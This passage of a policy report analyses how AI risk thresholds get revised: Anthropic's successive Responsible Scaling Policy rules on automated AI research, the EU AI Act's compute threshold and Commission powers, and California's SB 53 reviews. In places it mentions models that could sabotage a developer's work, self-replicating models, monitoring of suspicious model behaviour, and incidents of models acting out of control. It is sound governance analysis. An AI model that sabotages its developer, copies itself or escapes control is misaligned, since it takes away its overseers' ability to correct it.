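LiveCodeBench is a revisable suite. Its maintainers regularly add newly published contest problems so that evaluators can test a model on problems it can't have seen in training. This protects the trigger from contamination, but it also means that the 50% threshold refers to different problems each year. Suppose a model solves 55% of the whole collection and 42% of the problems from the past six months. Magic would have to start its danger tests if it used the first score but not if it used the second. Contest writers decide how hard the new problems are, and they have no reason to consider Magic's policy.

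### Anthropic takes the tests out of its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company then replaced those tasks without amending the policy. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this in its public change log, noting that one reading of the policy required an update first. The company thought the new tasks tested the same ability better, and it may well have been right. But outsiders learned of the change only when the company reviewed its first year under the policy.

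In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever tests they thought best. The company said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed so often that having the Board approve each one beforehand was impractical. The Board continued to approve the thresholds, but staff could change the tests without its approval.

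A default limited that freedom. If staff couldn't make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. As with Magic, missing evidence counted against the developer.

The same revision weakened an existing threshold. Under the first policy, a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. From October 2024, reaching that level only prompted more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities it had originally described were dangerous enough to require those safeguards. This did not involve any change to the test.

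The 2024 policy also introduced a threshold for AI research, which a model could cross in two ways. One was to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works for the company remotely. The other was to bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in how fast models improve through added computation and better algorithms. Staff could rule out both by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut soon stopped working, and by the end of 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours.

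Changes to the policy itself involve more people. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose them. The Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. This clause does not give the Trust a veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

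### Double what?

In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. The entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the latter by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024:

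4.2 (computation) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (improvements after pretraining) ≈ 35

A model would cross AI R&D-5 if it caused two years of such growth in one year. That is 35², or about 1,225-fold. Anthropic rounded this to roughly 1,000-fold, which is only 1.94 years of growth at the old rate. The third factor matters more because it was an informal estimate. If its true value were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would drop to about 550-fold.

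Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this calculation with a one-sentence test. The threshold now applied once Anthropic judged that a model could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new version removed the reference to an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest models had reached the earlier threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

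When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company's other reasons were unrelated to measurement. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later thresholds alone.

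Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold just as it became hard to show that models fell below it, which is what a critic of self-revision would predict. In its defense, the February text added a category for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the company's work, which covers much of what AI R&D-4 was meant to catch. But Anthropic planned to address that category by describing the risk and its precautions in regular reports, whereas AI R&D-4 had required strong security and a written case that the risk was acceptable.

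### Progress or productivity

Readers soon noticed that the February sentence could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles how much each researcher gets done. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) specified the first meaning.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Models improve because developers use more computation and because researchers find better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the flow of new methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times,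 and she raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as they are used up.

Anthropic would therefore have reached a threshold of doubled productivity much earlier. It reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had passed the productivity threshold by the spring, within weeks of ruling it out as a trigger.

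The April text also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It changed the baseline for doubling from 2018–2024 to the progress Anthropic would expect now if AI contributed little to research. Anthropic called the update minor on its website but referred to "some substantive changes" in the policy's change log.

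### The second baseline

The April baseline was the rate at which Anthropic would progress without AI, which nobody can observe, so it had to be estimated. Anthropic could also have met the April doubling condition without its models improving any faster than before. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 20 points a year. Easy improvements run out, and without AI it would now rise by only 10, but AI research tools keep it at 20. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, which meets the condition as worded in April.

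Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, excluded this case. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate the company had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there may be no reason to expect the trend to speed up.

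The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the slowdown might be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it, for example, progress could jump when the shortage ended. The company would already depend on AI for half its progress during the slowdown, and a drafter worried about humans losing track of the research might want the alarm to go off at that point.

Applying several versions of the rule to one company shows the effect of the baseline. Suppose the company's effective compute is growing 500-fold a year. The 35-fold baseline below is Anthropic's, and the other two are invented.

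| Version | Baseline growth per year | Growth needed to double the rate | Rate reached | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 35-fold, the 2018–2024 average | 1,225-fold | 1.75 times baseline | No |
| April 2026 | 20-fold, expected without AI | 400-fold | 2.07 times baseline | Yes |
| July 2026 | 30-fold, fastest sustained before AI helped much | 900-fold | 1.83 times baseline | No |

Growth multiplies from year to year, so the required growth is the baseline squared. In Anthropic's example, doubling a 9-fold baseline means 81-fold growth.

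Other invented baselines would give different results, but the July wording can never be easier to meet than the April wording, because it keeps the old comparison and adds another. It also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring further acceleration, while the April text required only that it "could". Anthropic changed the wording one week before July 15, the date METR's review of its next risk report refers to. The company published its reasons, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the April wording would have given a different answer. Still, a rule that lets a developer raise its own threshold a week before measuring itself needs very good evidence from outside, and little was available to outsiders.

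### A factor of 1.97

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. The company now relied heavily on leading indicators of how fast its research was moving. In the public version of the report, it wrote that these indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

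The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

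Both descriptions are true, and a rule with a sharp threshold rewards the second. Suppose the baseline is 15 index points a year and the threshold is twice that, or 30. A company at a factor of 1.97 has gained 29.55 points, less than half a point short. Lowering the baseline to 14.7 would raise its factor to 2.01 and put it over the threshold. No estimate of progress without AI is nearly precise enough to distinguish a baseline of 15 from one of 14.7.

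METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. The dispute was therefore more about how much certainty the public version conveyed than about whether the models had crossed it.

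The cause of the acceleration matters as well as its size, because the July text requires that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of it. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it also believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. The answer therefore depends on whether the requirement refers to what started the acceleration or what sustains it, and the policy's wording doesn't settle which.

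### Which index, and which years

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR also studied Anthropic directly, interviewing employees and getting access to internal data for about 11 weeks, until late October. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason.

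Cotra describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz also gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 around the estimate of two. The July text defines the baseline as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly, and neither period quite matches that. If AI was already helping in 2025, including that year raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach.

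Anthropic's policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" but doesn't name an index. The public figure in METR's assessment comes from the AECI, the company's own capability index. Anthropic can add benchmarks to it or recalculate it without asking the Board, because the index isn't part of the policy. These choices can matter near the threshold, since including recent internal models was enough to raise one estimate of the speedup.

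The estimate also covers only progress on well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best. If models are improving more slowly at choosing research directions or judging results, the index overstates the acceleration the policy is about. It could also understate that acceleration if the best models are becoming too capable for the benchmarks to measure.

Outsiders can't do much to settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The evaluators could publish their overall conclusions freely, and they add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who took no part in METR's project and saw none of the redacted material, concluded from the published version that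 Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Meeting the threshold on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings with the US securities regulator show how its position changed. Zinner compares three versions. In the first, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold.

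Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns a single model, while the determination concerns the direction of the company's research.

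The word "expect" had been in the policy since April, and the 2025 text had a similar phrase, "observed or projected". Including forecasts makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it, so a company that waits for the scores will always be late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look. Suppose a company's factor was 1.5 in January and rises steadily to 1.9 in October. Someone who counts only observed progress would find the threshold met in mid-December. Someone who looks three months ahead would find it met in September, and someone who looks twelve months ahead, in January. If acceleration is under way, a long enough forecast will nearly always reach two.

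Anthropic used this freedom to declare the threshold met before observed results required it, which is the cautious choice. It may have done so partly because a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a risk it knows about. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could instead refuse to forecast and wait for scores.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says the redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. A rival or regulator could dispute a benchmark score by rerunning the test, but has no test to rerun for the forecast.

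### What followed

Under the July text, meeting the threshold triggered a list of plans but did not oblige Anthropic to halt anything. The company would pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search those records for threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would test its models' alignment systematically and look for ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It would also report on this work, with external review. In the filing, Anthropic added only that it was still evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow.

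The same policy has a column of stricter measures that Anthropic thinks every leading developer should take at this point, including security that could withstand the strongest plausible attackers. The company says it cannot commit to these measures on its own.

The policy does promise to delay development, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must match their precautions or delay until it can. Neither promise applies if several rivals are close behind and there is no strong evidence that they are safe. Anthropic can still pause in that case, and says it would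 strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

The 2025 version was much closer to a halt trigger. If a model crossed AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have needed at least its next security standard, which was meant to stop governments from stealing a model. The policy also had an explicit pause clause for the standard below that one: if a model needed it and Anthropic hadn't met it, the company would stop training any model of equal or greater ability until it did. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. When people argued in 2026 about whether progress had doubled, the February rewrite had already removed most of what a doubling would have required.

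One firm duty remains. Anthropic must get external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold. The November determination rests on future models, and the company doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold, so it could argue that no current model counts and that the duty hasn't begun. METR's review shows that Anthropic will accept outside scrutiny before it has to. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy's wording and also helps propose its amendments.

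## The EU AI Act: the Commission's power to amend the threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the Act's main threshold for advanced models, which the European Parliament and the EU's governments set in 2024. No developer can change this threshold, unlike Anthropic's own, which the company can rewrite. The threshold is an amount of computation, and crossing it brings extra duties rather than a halt. The drafters of a halt trigger might still want a similar arrangement, in which the reviser is separate from the companies and other institutions can block a revision.

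### How a model crosses the line

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 sets out two ways a model can enter this category.

One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Evaluators should judge this with suitable tools, including benchmarks, but the article doesn't name any. The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.

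The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rough formula that works for many language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

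The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, even when its developer used far less computation.

Paragraph 3 of the article requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It must do so by delegated act, an EU measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under powers the law gives the Commission. Lawmakers explained their reasoning in Recital 111, where they called 10²⁵ an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

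Adding a benchmark would again require a choice between a static and a dynamic reference. A static reference would need another delegated act for each new edition of the test.

### Duties, fines and recalls

Article 52 requires a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market (a "provider") to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computation in advance, so the Commission's guidelines tell them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A regulator can therefore learn about a model before it exists, which is impossible with a capability test.

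According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can continue training the model throughout.

Article 93 comes closer to a halt. It allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request safety measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article sets no such condition for a recall. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

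Even a recall would only remove a model from the EU market, and the company could go on training its successor. The rules cover some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a product it sells or affect the rights of people in the EU. It is less clear whether they cover a model that only does AI research, which is the kind many proposals for halt triggers mainly target.

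### Who can change 10²⁵

Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state, who can advise but not veto. It then adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Both institutions have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

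A new figure adopted by the Commission on 1 January 2027 would normally apply from about 1 April, or from about 1 July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its own threshold in July 2026, one week before the date on which it measured itself.

A change to the threshold is hard to block. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, including those who don't vote. The Council needs a qualified majority, which always takes more than half of the member states, so France and Germany couldn't block a new figure alone. Neither institution can edit the delegated act, so if Parliament thinks the Commission has raised the figure too far, it can only reject the change and keep 10²⁵.

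| Who | Start a change to 10²⁵ | Block it | Delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Yes | Yes, by not acting | Yes, with no fixed limit |
| Parliament | No | Yes | By three months |
| Council | No | Yes | By three months |
| Member states' experts | No | No | Only while the Commission consults them |
| Providers | No | No | No |

Parliament and the Council could also change the figure by amending the Act itself, but the Commission would normally have to propose the amendment.

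The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before the term ends, by about November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either of them can also revoke the power at any time, though delegated acts already in force would remain in force. Revocation would freeze the threshold at the figure that applied that day until lawmakers amended the Act.

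Article 290 also restricts delegated acts to "non-essential elements" of a law. Lawmakers treated the 10²⁵ threshold as non-essential when they gave the Commission power to amend it. That is plausible while crossing the threshold leads only to safety duties. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice set a limit on what counts as non-essential when it annulled rules for sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted outside the full legislative procedure. The rules allowed border guards to stop ships and apprehend people, and the court held that such powers required political choices reserved for the legislature.

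On that reasoning, the Commission almost certainly couldn't use a delegated act to turn the 10²⁵ threshold into a ban on training. Drafters probably have less freedom to delegate a threshold when the consequences of crossing it are more serious. Delegation would therefore be harder to justify in a law that created a real halt trigger, because the threshold would determine whether a company could continue its main business. A court might still accept it if the law clearly defined the danger and left the Commission only to measure it.

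The procedure is much weaker when the Commission does nothing, because Parliament and the Council can object only to an act it has adopted. A government could sue, as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on those chemicals by December 2013. But that law set a deadline, while Article 51 requires a change only "when necessary", so a government would first have to prove that the 10²⁵ threshold no longer reflected the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that where a law sets no deadline, the Commission may choose when to act.

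### Changes that need no vote

The Commission has several ways to change which models the rules cover without amending the 10²⁵ threshold, and Parliament and the Council can't object to most of them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output a model can handle. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. A model can also qualify through its popularity, since the annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The annex doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria, so two officials could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model.

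The Commission needs a delegated act to change the annex, but it can designate a model under the annex without one. Designation is the fastest way to respond to a dangerous model that used little computation, though it works for one model at a time and depends on somebody noticing the danger. A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, or 31 if all seats are filled. The Commission can then investigate or designate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers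 lost control of models, and about AI systems that improve their successors.

#### Arguing a model out of the category

Article 52 lets providers argue that a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption of systemic risk "manifestly" into question. It can't cite its safeguards as proof that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a response to that risk.

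The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. A halt trigger would need a similar rule, since a developer could otherwise keep training while its challenge was pending. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

In judging these arguments, the Commission doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, because the "most advanced models" keep improving, according to the guidelines. Suppose a provider trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, when it was among the best in the world. In 2027 another provider trains a model with the same computation, but the leading models are far ahead by then. The second provider has a good argument for leaving the category, even if its model is as capable as the first.

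A relative standard is reasonable for deciding which companies should carry the heaviest duties, but it would work badly in a halt trigger. Some model is always the most advanced, so a halt would always apply to somebody. A model able to help build a weapon would also drop below the line once better models appeared, while remaining just as dangerous. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that systemic risk in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. The presumption at 10²⁵ is the part that gives a company a definite answer, which may be why people argue over it so much.

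#### Counting the operations

The guidelines also affect the result by stating which operations count. In general, a provider must include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. That covers computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text or images made by an AI), even samples the provider discards. The provider can leave out computation used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, for safety tests and for failed experiments.

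Suppose a provider uses 7 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, 1 × 10²⁴ for later training and 2.5 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ for an identical model and stay below the threshold.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, creates a bigger gap. The provider doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model. A small model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore stay well below the threshold, even if it got much of its ability from a larger model trained with 10²⁶.

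Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%. A provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. This is probably tolerable for safety duties, but with a halt trigger, one company could have to stop while another with an equal model did not.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them without a vote in Parliament or the Council. It has already used this freedom on a different threshold, the amount of computation that suggests a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that the draft set this at 10²². The final version, about three months later in July 2025, raised it to 10²³. The Commission explained that several of its original examples were research models from non-commercial groups, which it no longer considered representative. That may be a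 sound reason, but raising the 10²⁵ threshold tenfold would have required the full Article 97 procedure.

### The dispute over updating the figure

Criticism of the 10²⁵ threshold began before the rules applied. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) called the Commission under-resourced and described how more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold. All three let developers build more capable models with the same number of counted operations.

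The political pressure was mostly about who would have to comply. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the scientific panel, supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebuttals. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, since it could change the threshold on its own.

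*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), published by the regulation think tank CERRE, argues that one-dimensional computation thresholds departed significantly from the technology-neutral approach on which lawmakers had first built the Act. This objection is to the kind of measure, so changing the number wouldn't answer it. The capability benchmarks that lawmakers asked for might, but they would need all the maintenance that test suites need.

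In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis, which cited the news service MLex. The note gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He said the threshold was based on 2023 technology and expected tens of models to pass it in the following months.

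The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act without changing the 10²⁵ threshold. It took effect on 27 July and made 43 sets of changes, none of which amended Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. It rewrote parts of Article 97, but only to give the Commission other powers under the same procedure. The five-year term and the objection period for the threshold did not change. The Commission began enforcing the rules with fines on 2 August.

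The European Commission has described the Act as "easy and quick to adapt". The law does make adaptation fairly easy, since the Commission could have put a new threshold into effect within six months of adopting it. But the Commission set no new threshold in the nearly two years between gaining that power and the omnibus.

There is a case for waiting to change the threshold. Companies plan large training runs far ahead, and frequent changes would make it harder for them to know which rules will apply. Raising the figure just before enforcement began would also have released some companies from their duties before anyone had seen how those duties worked in practice. The Commission could decide to keep 10²⁵ for these reasons and publish that decision with its evidence. Without a published decision, outsiders can't tell whether it considers the figure right or hasn't finished its review.

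### What changes when the number stays the same

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more companies in 2026 than it did in 2023, because chips have become faster and developers have more of them. Better algorithms also let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year, while increasingly capable models fall below it.

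Anthropic's growth rates for 2018 to 2024, 4.2-fold a year for computation and 2.8-fold for algorithms, roughly indicate the size of both effects. If the same rates held for the three years after 2023, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁶ in 2023. Improvements after pretraining would add to this gain.

Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the threshold. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it if the Commission wanted to keep it at the same level of ability, while cheaper computation would be a reason to raise it if the Commission wanted to cover only the companies with the largest training runs. The table applies Anthropic's rates to three invented models under each aim.

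| Aim | Figure for 2026 | Model using 10²⁷ | Model using 2 × 10²⁵ | Model using 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the number alone | 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cover only the largest training runs | 10²⁵ × 4.2³ ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Keep the same level of ability | 10²⁵ ÷ 2.8³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The second and third figures differ by a factor of about 1,600. Both are extrapolations, and the second is too high if training runs have grown more slowly since 2024, but no plausible correction would bring them close together. A promise only to "update" the threshold could therefore mean either raising or lowering it.

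The Act's wording supports a higher figure, because thresholds are meant to reflect the state of the art and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. France and Germany also wanted a higher figure. The lowest figure in the table would be politically difficult to adopt, since it is less than five times the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose. But a halt trigger is intended to stop models at a dangerous level of ability, so its figure would have to fall as algorithms improved.

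If the Commission raised the threshold, it could still designate a model below the new figure that had high-impact capabilities. However, the guidelines treat crossing the computation threshold as the main event that obliges a provider to notify the Commission. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶ without adding benchmarks, the developer of a very capable model at 5 × 10²⁵ would no longer have to report the model, and officials would have to find it themselves.

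Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ leaves that burden on the companies. But as more models that are well behind the most advanced ones cross it, more providers will have grounds to argue that theirs shouldn't count. The Commission would then have to decide, one company at a time, how far behind a model must be before the rules stop applying to it. Parliament and the Council would have at least three months to reject the same judgement if the Commission put it in a delegated act, but they have no such power over its decision about a single provider.

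## Scheduled reviews and waiting periods

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold "when necessary" but sets no date. Other laws specify the timing. A review date, such as the one in California's AI law, obliges someone to look at a threshold again by a certain day, which helps keep it from being neglected. A waiting period delays a new threshold after its announcement, which guards against hasty changes. US export controls on fast computers had a waiting period, and officials spent more than a decade raising a technical threshold that kept going out of date.

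### California's yearly review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to stop training. It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

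The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes the full review clause. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update these definitions. Only the Legislature can change the law, and it has no duty to respond. The State of California's official register entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates up to 2039 and showed no filing in August 2026, before the first report was due.

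Earlier proposals would have let officials update legal definitions themselves. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new board. An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power. Lawmakers replaced it with yearly recommendations in response to opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill more generally.

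The law also limits what the department can recommend. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a federal agency could in effect change California's threshold. The department should also aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training starts whether the law covers them. These aims favour computation over capability tests, because nobody knows before training what a model will score. If the yearly review changes anything, it will probably change the number rather than the kind of measure.

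A recommendation also takes a long time to become law. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. If the department reports on January 1, 2027 and the Legislature passes a bill that year, the new definition would normally apply from January 1, 2028, 19 months after public comments for the report closed on June 1, 2026.

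In September 2026, before the first scheduled report, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans amid alarm over AI systems that had acted out of control (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his administration published the results, including mandatory safety standards and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still recommendations, but they come much closer to a halt trigger than anything in SB 53.

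*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the difficulty that SB 53 was meant to ease. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A yearly review makes it easier to start with an imperfect number, provided someone acts on it.

### Licences for fast computers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export fast computers to certain countries, because buyers could use them for weapons design, codebreaking and other military work. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher figure meant greater raw speed but did not show how well a machine would run a particular program.

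In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the changes. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. It raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, and from 1996 the limit depended on the destination country. "Tier 3" covered about 50 countries that worried the government, including China, Russia and India. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in those countries, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000.

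| Date | Tier 3 limit, MTOPS | Increase |
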